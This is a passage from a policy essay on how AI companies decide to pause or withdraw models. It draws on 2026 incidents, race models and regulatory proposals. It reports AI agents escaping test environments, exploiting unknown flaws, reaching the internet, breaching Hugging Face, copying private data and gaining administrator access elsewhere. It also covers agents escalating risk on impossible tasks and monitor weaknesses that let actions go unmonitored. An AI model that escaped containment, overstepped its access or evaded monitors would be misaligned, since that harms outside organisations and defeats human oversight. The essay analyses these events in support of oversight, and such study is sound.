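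These two decisions are stricter than OpenAI's general pledge to respond, including by slowing or stopping, whenever it finds that going ahead would pose an unacceptable safety risk. In August the company's managers waited for the tests, whereas the pledge would allow a manager to carry on if no such risk had been found because the tests were unfinished.

Customers kept access to GPT-5.6 Sol throughout, although agents running that model had also taken part in the attack and had copied some private test data from Hugging Face to a public page. OpenAI argues that the customers' version has protections that the evaluation lacked. After the attack, it designed a test of how readily a model attacks the systems around it, and found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. It also ran its automatic reviewer on some of the recorded sessions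 and found that the reviewer would have flagged many dangerous actions.

This is a sensible reason to treat the product differently from the research model, because the safeguard that failed was not the one protecting customers. But OpenAI produced this evidence after the attack, so it could not have relied on it when it left Sol on sale in July. If it had other evidence at the time, someone would have had to present it then to meet the burden of proof.

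OpenAI is now also rewarding models for recognising a broken or impossible task and stopping safely, which could end a dangerous run even if no monitor notices anything. Agents that got stuck rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky methods. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and these accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack. A time limit on unsolved tasks might have some of the same effect, and like a reactor's completion time, it would not depend on anyone agreeing that something was wrong.

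### Would newer monitoring have prevented the attack?

In October, OpenAI reported that it had tested its expanded monitoring system on records of the July attack. In the test, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their test area and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, Business Today reports. OpenAI believes responders would have had time to interrupt the agents "well before" they reached outside services, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

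OpenAI ran this test itself, after the failure in July, but it does show that the records contained enough signs of trouble for a monitor to detect. Concealment by the agents therefore doesn't fully explain the failure. No one had switched the monitors on, and they would probably have helped.

But the designers already knew what they were looking for. In its August account, OpenAI says it used hindsight from reviewing the incident to make its monitor better at detecting this kind of behaviour. If the October system included those improvements, the result is like a classifier's score on test requests that leaked into its training data. The system might score lower on a different kind of attack.

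Replaying one attack also doesn't measure how often a monitor raises false alarms. A system that flagged every session would have caught the escape too. Judging whether staff would have acted on this alert would require knowing how many false alarms the system raises in an ordinary month.

The strongest reason for caution is that staff received the 27 June alert two weeks before the attack, much more than 30 hours, and let the evaluation continue. The replay shows when an alert would have arrived, but an alert prevents harm only if somebody stops the activity. If the replay is accurate, the 30-minute rule that OpenAI adopted in August would have required the agents to stop about an hour after their first escape, unless staff could show that the alert was false.

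The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reviewed part of the system in a pilot earlier that year and found several weaknesses. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Until someone does, the repaired part of the monitoring is an unproven safeguard, even though no one has reported a fault in it.

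### Eleven days in September

On 20 September 2026, a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time the monitors were on, and they flagged the breach within 15 minutes. A staff member began to examine the alert three minutes later. Staff stopped the run after about two and a half hours.

That was roughly 200 times as fast as the 22 days between the June alert and the first stop in July. It was still at least an hour and a half later than the 30-minute rule calls for, whether the two and a half hours began with the breach or the alert. According to Business Today, the quick alert let the team investigate while the run was still under way. Under a conservative decision rule, the team would avoid investigating during the run, because the agent remains connected while people discuss what it is doing. Engineers can usually examine the records just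 as well after the run has stopped.

OpenAI then went beyond the single run and urgently halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome, a Chinese technology site. Only one model in training had reportedly escaped, but the others relied on similar isolation. EDF had applied the same reasoning to its reactors at Chooz. The published accounts describe a pause in training, evaluation and internal use, but no withdrawal of a customer product. OpenAI separately held back a planned release, GPT-6.1 Astra.

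During OpenAI's 11-day pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of the research environments and succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's report that the agents found previously unknown flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired its systems, tightened the network restrictions and notified the makers of the affected software. It resumed training and internal use on 1 October.

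The pause gave staff time to fix one configuration error and, like the inspection at Davis-Besse, also revealed faults that nobody had been looking for. If OpenAI had repaired the known error and restarted the same afternoon, as it had essentially done on 5 July, those faults would have stayed in place under its most capable models.

In its case for restarting, OpenAI said only that its testers had not found a route to the internet that agents could *trivially* exploit while hiding from the monitors. There might still be a route that takes effort, or one that the monitors would notice. If the monitors did notice, safety would again depend on how quickly staff responded to the alert, and in September they took two and a half hours.

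OpenAI has restricted its models' live internet access during training, and they now practise on a stored collection of web pages instead. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the restriction will continue until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Anyone who wants to reconnect the models must therefore show that the safeguards are good enough, although OpenAI has not described what evidence would be sufficient. Such a restriction is easier to maintain than a pause because training continues.

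### Anthropic's tests and a government order

Anthropic had a similar failure in its own security tests. Hindustan Times (2026), drawing on Reuters' account of Anthropic's stock market filing, reports that four of the company's models reached real computer systems outside their test environments. An outside testing partner had left internet access on despite instructions to turn it off. Like many of OpenAI's agents, one model was working on an impossible task. It gained administrator access to another organisation's system, changed settings and read a person's private data.

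The sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and any monitoring in place did not lead anyone to stop them sooner. Anthropic had disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in tests going back to April, and the filing may describe some of the same incidents. Neither account gives the date the company first learned that something was wrong.

In response, Anthropic suspended some pre-release security tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments. According to its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the pause lasted several weeks. The filing also discloses that Anthropic delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month while it strengthened its protection against theft of model weights. The company did not wait for a theft before delaying, so the burden of proof was on the case for going ahead. However, the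 training had not begun, so the delay is closer to a release gate than to a stop.

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that in mid-August, Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report and called a pause on its most capable models unnecessary as long as its safeguards held. This position is consistent with the halted tests, because a company can stop a risky kind of test and still have good reasons to keep its main models running. Publishing the report was also a serious attempt to meet the burden of proof.

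The case for continued service is weakest where it assumes that the safeguards hold. In the security tests, Anthropic had a written instruction to turn the internet off, and the problem arose because its partner did not follow it. A risk report describes the safeguards as they were when somebody last checked them, so it can support continued service only if somebody keeps checking them.

Two months earlier, on the US government's order of 12 June, Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 from all its users until it had a classifier that blocked the known bypass. The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a leading product for 19 days and bring it back. It does not show whether Anthropic would have preferred a narrower measure, such as sending more topics to the weaker model that already handled some dangerous ones, because the government gave the order. Anthropic restored access in stages, which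 was prudent because a fault in the new classifier would at first have affected only some users. As with OpenAI's repair of 5 July, however, blocking one known bypass does not guarantee that attackers won't find another.

### A model that stayed available

In August 2026, a researcher reported that an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced explicit content that the company's usage rules forbid. Scott's *When AI Fails, Who Decides Whether to Pull the Plug?* says the model did so in response to all ten direct requests, without any tricks. The researcher submitted the finding to Anthropic's programme that rewards reports of security flaws and received only automated replies. The model stayed on sale, including through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services, and handled about 1.17 million requests on one day that month.

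Ten requests are a small sample, but they are enough to rule out an occasional slip. A model that complied with three in four such requests would comply with ten in a row only about 6 percent of the time. The source is a bigger problem than the sample size, because Scott's brief is a second-hand summary, apparently written with an AI co-author, and it names neither the researcher nor anyone at Anthropic.

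The facts in the brief show only that the model remained available and nobody replied in person. They don't establish that this was a decision to keep a flawed model live, as the brief calls it. Possibly no one with the authority to restrict the model read the report, in which case the model stayed available without anyone deciding that it should.

Withdrawing Opus 4.6 would probably have been the wrong response. Explicit text that a user requested is a minor harm compared with help building a weapon, and many customers' products would have stopped working. But Anthropic had other options, such as adding a filter for explicit content or moving customers to a newer model. Choosing one of these was the prudent response, even if its policies allowed it to do nothing.

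The burden of proof matters more for what the finding might imply about other topics. A model that ignores one of its developer's prohibitions ten times out of ten may still follow the rest, since developers usually put more effort into preventing dangerous answers. Anthropic could check this in an afternoon by rerunning its tests of weapons and hacking requests on the version customers were using. Without recent results from such tests, the model's refusal training is unproven on the topics where failure would do the most harm.

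### How long did each company take?

The table shows the time from the first reported warning to the first reported stop. The starting points are not strictly comparable, because some companies count from an automatic alert and others from when staff were sure.

| Case | Warning to first stop | What stopped | What kept running | What allowed the restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | About a day after OpenAI judged the update faulty | The update | ChatGPT, on the earlier version | No restart; OpenAI changed its release reviews |
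| Grok, July 2025 | Several hours | Public replies on X | Private use; a new model launched | Removal of the old instructions |
| OpenAI long-horizon model, 2026 | Not disclosed | Internal use | Not disclosed | New tests, training and monitoring |
| Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | 54 days from the first internet access; 22 from the June alert | Evaluations, then much frontier training | Customer products and some research | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
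| OpenAI, September 2026 | About two and a half hours | The run, then all training and evaluation of the most capable models | Customer products | Escape tests, repairs and no live internet |
| Anthropic's security tests, 2026 | Not disclosed; sessions ran for 10 to 34 hours | Some evaluations and riskier training | Customer products | Not disclosed |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Not disclosed | Two models, for all users | Other Claude models | A classifier against the known bypass |
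| Opus 4.6, August 2026 | No stop reported | Nothing | The model | Not applicable |

Developers seem to have responded faster when the failure was more obvious. The two chatbots failed in public, where users could post examples within minutes, and their developers responded within a day or so. The response to the Hugging Face agents was the slowest, because their early behaviour was visible only to staff and could have had an innocent explanation. A conservative decision rule matters most when the failure is not obvious, and the September response suggests that better monitoring and a written deadline can help in such cases. With only one case, however, we cannot separate the effect of the deadline from that of the very embarrassing attack shortly before.

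OpenAI appears in four of the eight rows partly because it has published more than its competitors. The public knows about the dismissed alert of 27 June because OpenAI disclosed it. A company that dismissed ten such alerts and published nothing would appear to have dismissed none. Scott reports that Guidelight AI Standards, which graded five developers on their published plans for containing a rogue model, gave OpenAI the highest mark, 3 out of 5, mainly because it had paused work and described its steps. Anthropic and Meta scored lowest. A company with good procedures that it kept private would still score badly.

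Some evidence about the July attack comes from outside OpenAI. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew that it was responsible, the security company CrowdStrike advised on the investigation, and METR and Redwood Research published their own report on how the agents behaved. The pause of the long-horizon model, by contrast, is known only from the company that ordered it.

Stopping a training run also differs from withdrawing a product. OpenAI bore most of the immediate burden itself when it paused training in August and September. Withdrawing a model interrupts customers' work and may do harm that the company cannot see. That is a legitimate reason to ask for stronger grounds before withdrawing a product, but it also makes a developer's willingness to pause training weak evidence that it would withdraw one.

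Only three of the seven stops took something away from customers. ChatGPT users got the previous version of GPT-4o back within about a day, Grok users lost its public replies but could still talk to it privately, and Fable 5 users lost the model by government order. No company in these cases chose to withdraw a whole model that customers relied on because the company could no longer show that a safeguard worked.

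## How does commercial pressure weaken the rule in AI companies, and what can resist it?

A developer that withdraws a model starts to lose sales within the hour, and most of its customers can switch to a competitor's model the same day. Anthropic's head, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that a race to the bottom, "spurred by commercial incentives", can make AI's risks more acute. This pressure can affect the rule months before a safeguard fails, when the company rewrites it, or on the day of the failure, when the people deciding whether to withdraw the model think of investors, customers and rivals.

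### Pledges that depend on a rival

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless the necessary safeguards were already in place. The AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake* describes how version 3 of Anthropic's policy replaced that promise with commitments that depend more on what rival developers do. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

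Suppose a new model is ready but its weapons classifier is not. Anthropic's old promise would have required it to wait, but the policy Semafor describes requires this only if the company is well ahead of its competitors. Anthropic may still choose to wait, but the size of its lead is unrelated to whether the classifier works, and a company is least likely to have a large lead when competition is strongest.

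In April 2025, OpenAI added to its policy that if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level, presumably than the other developer's.

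These conditions have some value because outsiders would at least learn that OpenAI had used the clause. But a company can most easily show that it adds little risk after a rival has already added a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival's unprotected model gives attackers 1,000 useful answers a month. If OpenAI relaxes a filter and its model gives them 50 more, the total rises by 5 percent. A third developer that adds another 50 can then compare them with a total of 1,050. Each step is small, as it was when NASA's engineers got used to scorched O-rings. A nuclear plant doesn't get extra time to repair a failed diesel generator just because another plant is running without one.

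A company may have good reasons to loosen a pledge. The AI Monitor acknowledges that a hard stop may be too brittle for AI, because tests lag behind what models can do. Looser wording also does not always lead to looser conduct. According to the technology blog Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". So the company was delaying a model at about the time it dropped its pledge to do so. Even so, outsiders have lost a standard to hold Anthropic to. If it carries on with a doubtful safeguard, critics can call that unwise, but they will find it harder to call it a broken promise.

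### Who pays for a stop?

Anthropic filed its public share prospectus on 26 October 2026. In it, the company warned investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, Hindustan Times reports. Tech Trenches quotes another passage, in which the company warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". The offering that followed raised $81 billion, the most on record, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

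These warnings show that Anthropic expects delays to cost its shareholders money. Investors can sue over a risk that a prospectus leaves out, so lawyers list every one they can think of, and the warnings aren't evidence that any shareholder has asked the company to hurry. But the share price can now react to each decision within minutes. Scripps News put Anthropic's value at around $1.3 trillion at the end of November, so a 1 percent fall would wipe out $13 billion. In the example of the failing classifier, a ten-day stop cost $20 million, so an executive watching the share price could see a loss 650 times as large. Much of that loss might not harm the public, because if customers move to a competitor, its owners gain what Anthropic's owners lose.

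Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against returns to shareholders. That gives some protection to directors who decide to stop a deployment, but it does not require them to do so.

A developer deciding whether to stop a model should consider the harm to customers who depend on it, but the developer feels the loss of customers most directly. A marketing firm that can switch to another model in an afternoon suffers little from a stop, yet the developer loses the account. A hospital that has built its records system around one model can't switch quickly, so the developer keeps the account while patients bear the harm. A developer that measured the harm of stopping by its own lost revenue would be too slow to stop the marketing service and too quick to stop the hospital's.

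There is little evidence that customers' dependence has kept a doubtful model running. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, around the time it was delaying training of a future model. These releases are consistent with this pattern but don't prove it. The AI Monitor advises business customers to ask suppliers for notice of changes and rollback rights, and to plan their own fallbacks. It is also easier for a developer to stop a model when its customers have a working fallback.

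### A race between two companies

Suppose, using invented figures, that companies A and B sell similar models, each earns $100 million a month, and both have begun to doubt the same kind of safeguard. Pausing costs a company $10 million in sales. If only one company pauses, customers worth another $50 million move to the one still running. Each company that continues also costs A and B $20 million each on average, because an accident would bring lawsuits and frighten customers away from the whole industry. The table shows each company's earnings in millions of dollars.

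| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A 90, B 90 | A 20, B 130 |
| A continues | A 130, B 20 | A 60, B 60 |

If B pauses, A earns 130 by continuing and 90 by pausing. If B continues, A earns 60 by continuing and 20 by pausing. Whatever B does, A earns more by continuing, and the same is true of B. Both therefore continue and earn 60 each, although each would have earned 90 if both had paused. None of these figures includes harm to the public.

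Whether A benefits from pausing depends on how many customers switch to B. By pausing, A avoids $20 million in accident losses but gives up $10 million in sales, plus any sales that move to B. If less than $10 million would move to B, A should pause even if it cares only about its own profit.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a more general race in which *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 after a disaster. The paper calls *e* enmity, meaning how much a team minds losing.

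Suppose the teams choose without knowing anyone's capability, including their own. If all of them have safety level *s* and one team lowers its level by a small amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/*μ*, and each extra win is worth *e* × *s* to it. But in the 1/*n* of races it would have won anyway, it gives up *d* of safety. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = *μ* / (*n* × *e*),

and if the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses full safety.

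For two teams with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, the safety level is one half, so half of the races end in disaster. With four teams, three-quarters do. If there are two teams and they mind losing only half as much (*e* = ½), the safety level rises to 1 and the risk disappears.

More knowledge can make the race more dangerous. If the two teams with *e* = 1 know their own capabilities before they choose, the average risk of disaster rises from one-half to two-thirds. If they also know each other's capabilities, the leading team's safety level equals its lead over the other. A company that pauses only when it has a significant lead behaves much like the leading team.

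The model covers a single race with one winner and contains no data on real developers. It fits a contest for a decisive breakthrough better than it fits a chat service, which can lose customers one month and win them back the next.

### Would a lone pause help a less careful rival?

Anthropic defended its policy change with a similar argument. According to The AI Monitor, the argument is that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the less careful ones may set the pace, and the careful one is less able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He also thinks a leading company can improve the others. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety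 practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

Even if this defence is right about a particular company, it may be a poor basis for a general policy, because any company that considers itself more careful than its rivals can use it. The AI Monitor calls it a serious argument, but objects that a commitment which depends on rivals becomes negotiable when it is most needed. The blogger Zvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that, by Amodei's own account, a company that fell to second place could still influence others, though Amodei says the effect is weaker there.

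Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, rejects the conclusion altogether in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed, he would have developers resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead.

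Both men are mainly concerned with developing new models, and a company's research continues while one deployed model is offline for ten days. According to the Associated Press report, Amodei said American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A ten-day stop could lose customers, but it would hardly change who is ahead. The race argument is therefore a weak reason to keep a doubtful model in service.

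Even a delay in training may matter less than it seems. Lifland's group estimates that postponing one of Anthropic's large training runs by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. Lifland himself thinks this figure is slightly too low. Amodei calls the same six weeks "substantial", but he is comparing the delay with the gaps between companies, so both may be right. On Lifland's estimate, the delay gives everyone else very little extra time to prepare.

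### The delays that companies accepted

On 28 September 2026, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not met safety standards in internal tests, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The concerns included whether it stayed within what users had authorised and accurately told them what it had done. The conference would have been an obvious occasion to launch it, so the decision is good evidence that a company can act on safety test results even when it has a commercial reason to launch.

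It is weaker evidence about deployed models, because customers lost nothing they already had. OpenAI was also in the middle of its 11-day pause after an agent escaped. Another accident would have been very damaging, so commercial interest may have favoured caution that week.

Outside experts could not judge how difficult OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout was. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, supported the decision but said the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of Oxford University also welcomed it and said such choices should not rest solely on a company's voluntary process.

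Anthropic's announcement of 30 November covered two delays, which some news reports treated as one. The company moved the start of *pretraining*, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue, and that the company will wait longer if it finds its safety and security improvements insufficient in January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this delay.

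Anthropic also held back general releases of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. This resembles the duty manager's problem, since Anthropic withheld the models over doubts about its classifiers, without any reported harm. But again the models were not yet on general release, and Anthropic kept selling its existing ones.

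The company's shares closed 15.9 percent higher that day, at $106.45. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that they were up about 7 percent at the open. The rise suggests that investors do not always punish caution.

Several other things could explain the rise. MSCI was adding Anthropic to one of its share indexes after the market closed, so funds that track the index had to buy the shares. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reports that the shares had already risen about 11 percent on the previous trading day and were up more than 3 percent before Monday's opening. CFi.CN's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026) adds that several banks had begun to recommend the shares, and that bargain hunters had bought them after they fell below the $83 offer price.

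Anthropic's shares had fallen to $73.85 on 25 November, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026). By the last close before the essay, they had rebounded 24 percent to $91.88. A few days after the essay, they rose another 8.3 percent on the day Nasdaq announced that they would join the Nasdaq 100. Investors had already learned of a training delay from the October prospectus, and Tech Trenches takes it to be the same one.

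One day's trading cannot separate these causes. At most, it shows that a six-week delay to a future model did not alarm investors. They might react differently if Anthropic withdrew a product that was earning money.

Outsiders also have to take the company's word for the delay. Customers notice within minutes when a company withdraws a product, but outsiders can't distinguish a postponed training run from one always planned for January. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready. The blog makes the same complaint about Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones. It does accept that the training schedule changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

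### Who should be able to stop a model?

The leaders who have the final say on OpenAI's safeguards are also responsible for revenue. A company could give the power to stop a model to someone without that responsibility. This would weaken the influence of investors and customers when an alarm is raised, because the decision would not fall to a manager who might be thinking about the quarter's sales.

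The evidence for this remedy comes from nuclear plants, not AI companies. Operators on shift at a nuclear plant can shut down the reactor themselves. For the separation to work, it has to cover pay and dismissal as well as reporting lines. CFi.CN reports that Amodei and his sister Daniela, a co-founder, each sold about $280 million of shares in Anthropic's offering. A duty manager paid partly in shares has the same financial interest on a smaller scale. If executives can overrule her the next morning, her authority lasts only overnight, though that may be long enough to find out whether the alarm was real.

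Publishing restart criteria makes it harder to end a stop early. Amodei says the pretraining delay could grow "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", a test that only Anthropic can apply. The company could instead announce, for example, that it will start pretraining only after a hired team has spent four weeks trying and failing to steal a dummy set of model weights. If it then started without that test, its staff and outside evaluators could see that it had broken its rule.

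Companies can still choose easy criteria for resuming deployment or train a model to pass them. Barez warns that a model can score better on the tests that revealed a problem while the problem remains. Good criteria would therefore include tests the engineers had not seen. Reactors and aircraft already return to service on the basis of stated evidence, but there is no comparable record of whether AI companies would follow the criteria they publish.

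Staff who object may be the only people able to reveal that a safeguard has failed, and objecting can cost them money. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months. According to NDTV, Jacob Coxon resigned over safety concerns before his shares vested.

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself. An engineer who cannot tell whether a classifier works may be unable to point to a specific danger. But if her company's published safety framework set a deadline for pausing, she would only have to report that staff had missed it. Legal protection therefore helps much more when a company has a written stopping rule. The law is too new for anyone to know whether staff will rely on it. It also doesn't remove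 competitive pressure, because a company that acts on her report may still lose customers.

### Evaluators who can see inside

Outside evaluators could check claims that the public cannot. According to Johnson, Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access". With the right records, an evaluator could confirm that a training run had moved from November to January, or list the jobs that used a new model during its 14-day wait.

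One remedy is to give outside evaluators inside access, and there is some direct evidence from AI companies that such evaluators can find things that matter to a decision about stopping. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR and Redwood Research also found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring.

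Evaluators do not see everything, however. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Zvi writes that developers have not given the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators also cannot stop a model. They can make it harder for a company to hide a bad decision, but someone else has to act on their findings.

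### Shared thresholds

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, responds to the race by proposing shared safety standards for the industry. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before building models beyond an agreed level of capability. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. The proposal builds on a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

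In the payoff table, an agreement that both companies trusted would let them pause together and earn 90 each instead of 60. The proposal also puts the burden of proof on the developer that wants to go further. But it concerns new, more capable models, so it might not cover what a manager should do when a classifier fails on a model already in use.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model scores lower. Infocom, a Greek technology site drawing on TechCrunch, reports that Pachocki admits the scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its scores with internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

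The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. Without enforcement, common measurements might make matters worse. In the example from *Racing to the Precipice*, teams that knew more about where they stood took more risks. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September, also calls for common ways to report incidents. Reports of failed safeguards would probably be safer to share than capability scores, because rivals could learn what to fix without learning much about who is ahead.

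### A regulator that can say no

A regulator can impose the same rule on every company in its country, including those that would never sign an agreement. In the payoff table, a penalty above $40 million for continuing would make pausing the better choice for each company, whatever the other did. If the regulator caught only half of the offenders, the penalty would have to exceed $80 million.

Amodei asks for such a regulator in his November essay. The regulator could use a defined legal process to block public releases, internal use and training that posed an unacceptable risk. He also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days, by law, before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Lifland expects bitter arguments over which models to block, because the science of risk assessment is still weak. He still supports giving a regulator the power to block them, because he trusts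 companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work.

How well a power to block AI models would resist commercial pressure depends on who has to prove what. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Washington and Politico reported in October. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a federal judge to halt a model, and only by showing an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Officials would have had to forecast a disaster, as the dissenters on Davis-Besse were asked to do, and a failing classifier with no known victims would not have been enough. Amodei's essay instead proposes blocking models that reach a capability threshold "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". A company's model could then be blocked because its safeguards were inadequate, even if nobody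 could predict an accident.

Some evidence suggests that official powers to stop products work. The American order of June 2026 took Fable 5 away from all its users for 19 days. The AI Monitor also points to car safety, where American manufacturers certify their own vehicles but a regulator can compel a recall. But the regulator with the power to stop the Davis-Besse reactor drafted the order and never issued it. The AI Monitor acknowledges that outside authorities may not yet be competent enough to make the final decision about AI models. Tech Trenches objects that a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford the extra tests and waiting periods more easily than a small challenger. An American regulator also cannot stop a Chinese developer, which is partly why Lifland wants an international agreement.

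Even if every company followed the same rule, one whose classifier failed would have to stop while rivals with working classifiers could take its customers. Companies would therefore have a commercial reason to avoid discovering failures, perhaps by testing less often or choosing easier test requests. A regulator could weaken that incentive by treating an overdue test as a failure, as a reactor's licence does in principle. It would also need evaluators, and staff protected from retaliation, to report when someone quietly makes the tests easier.
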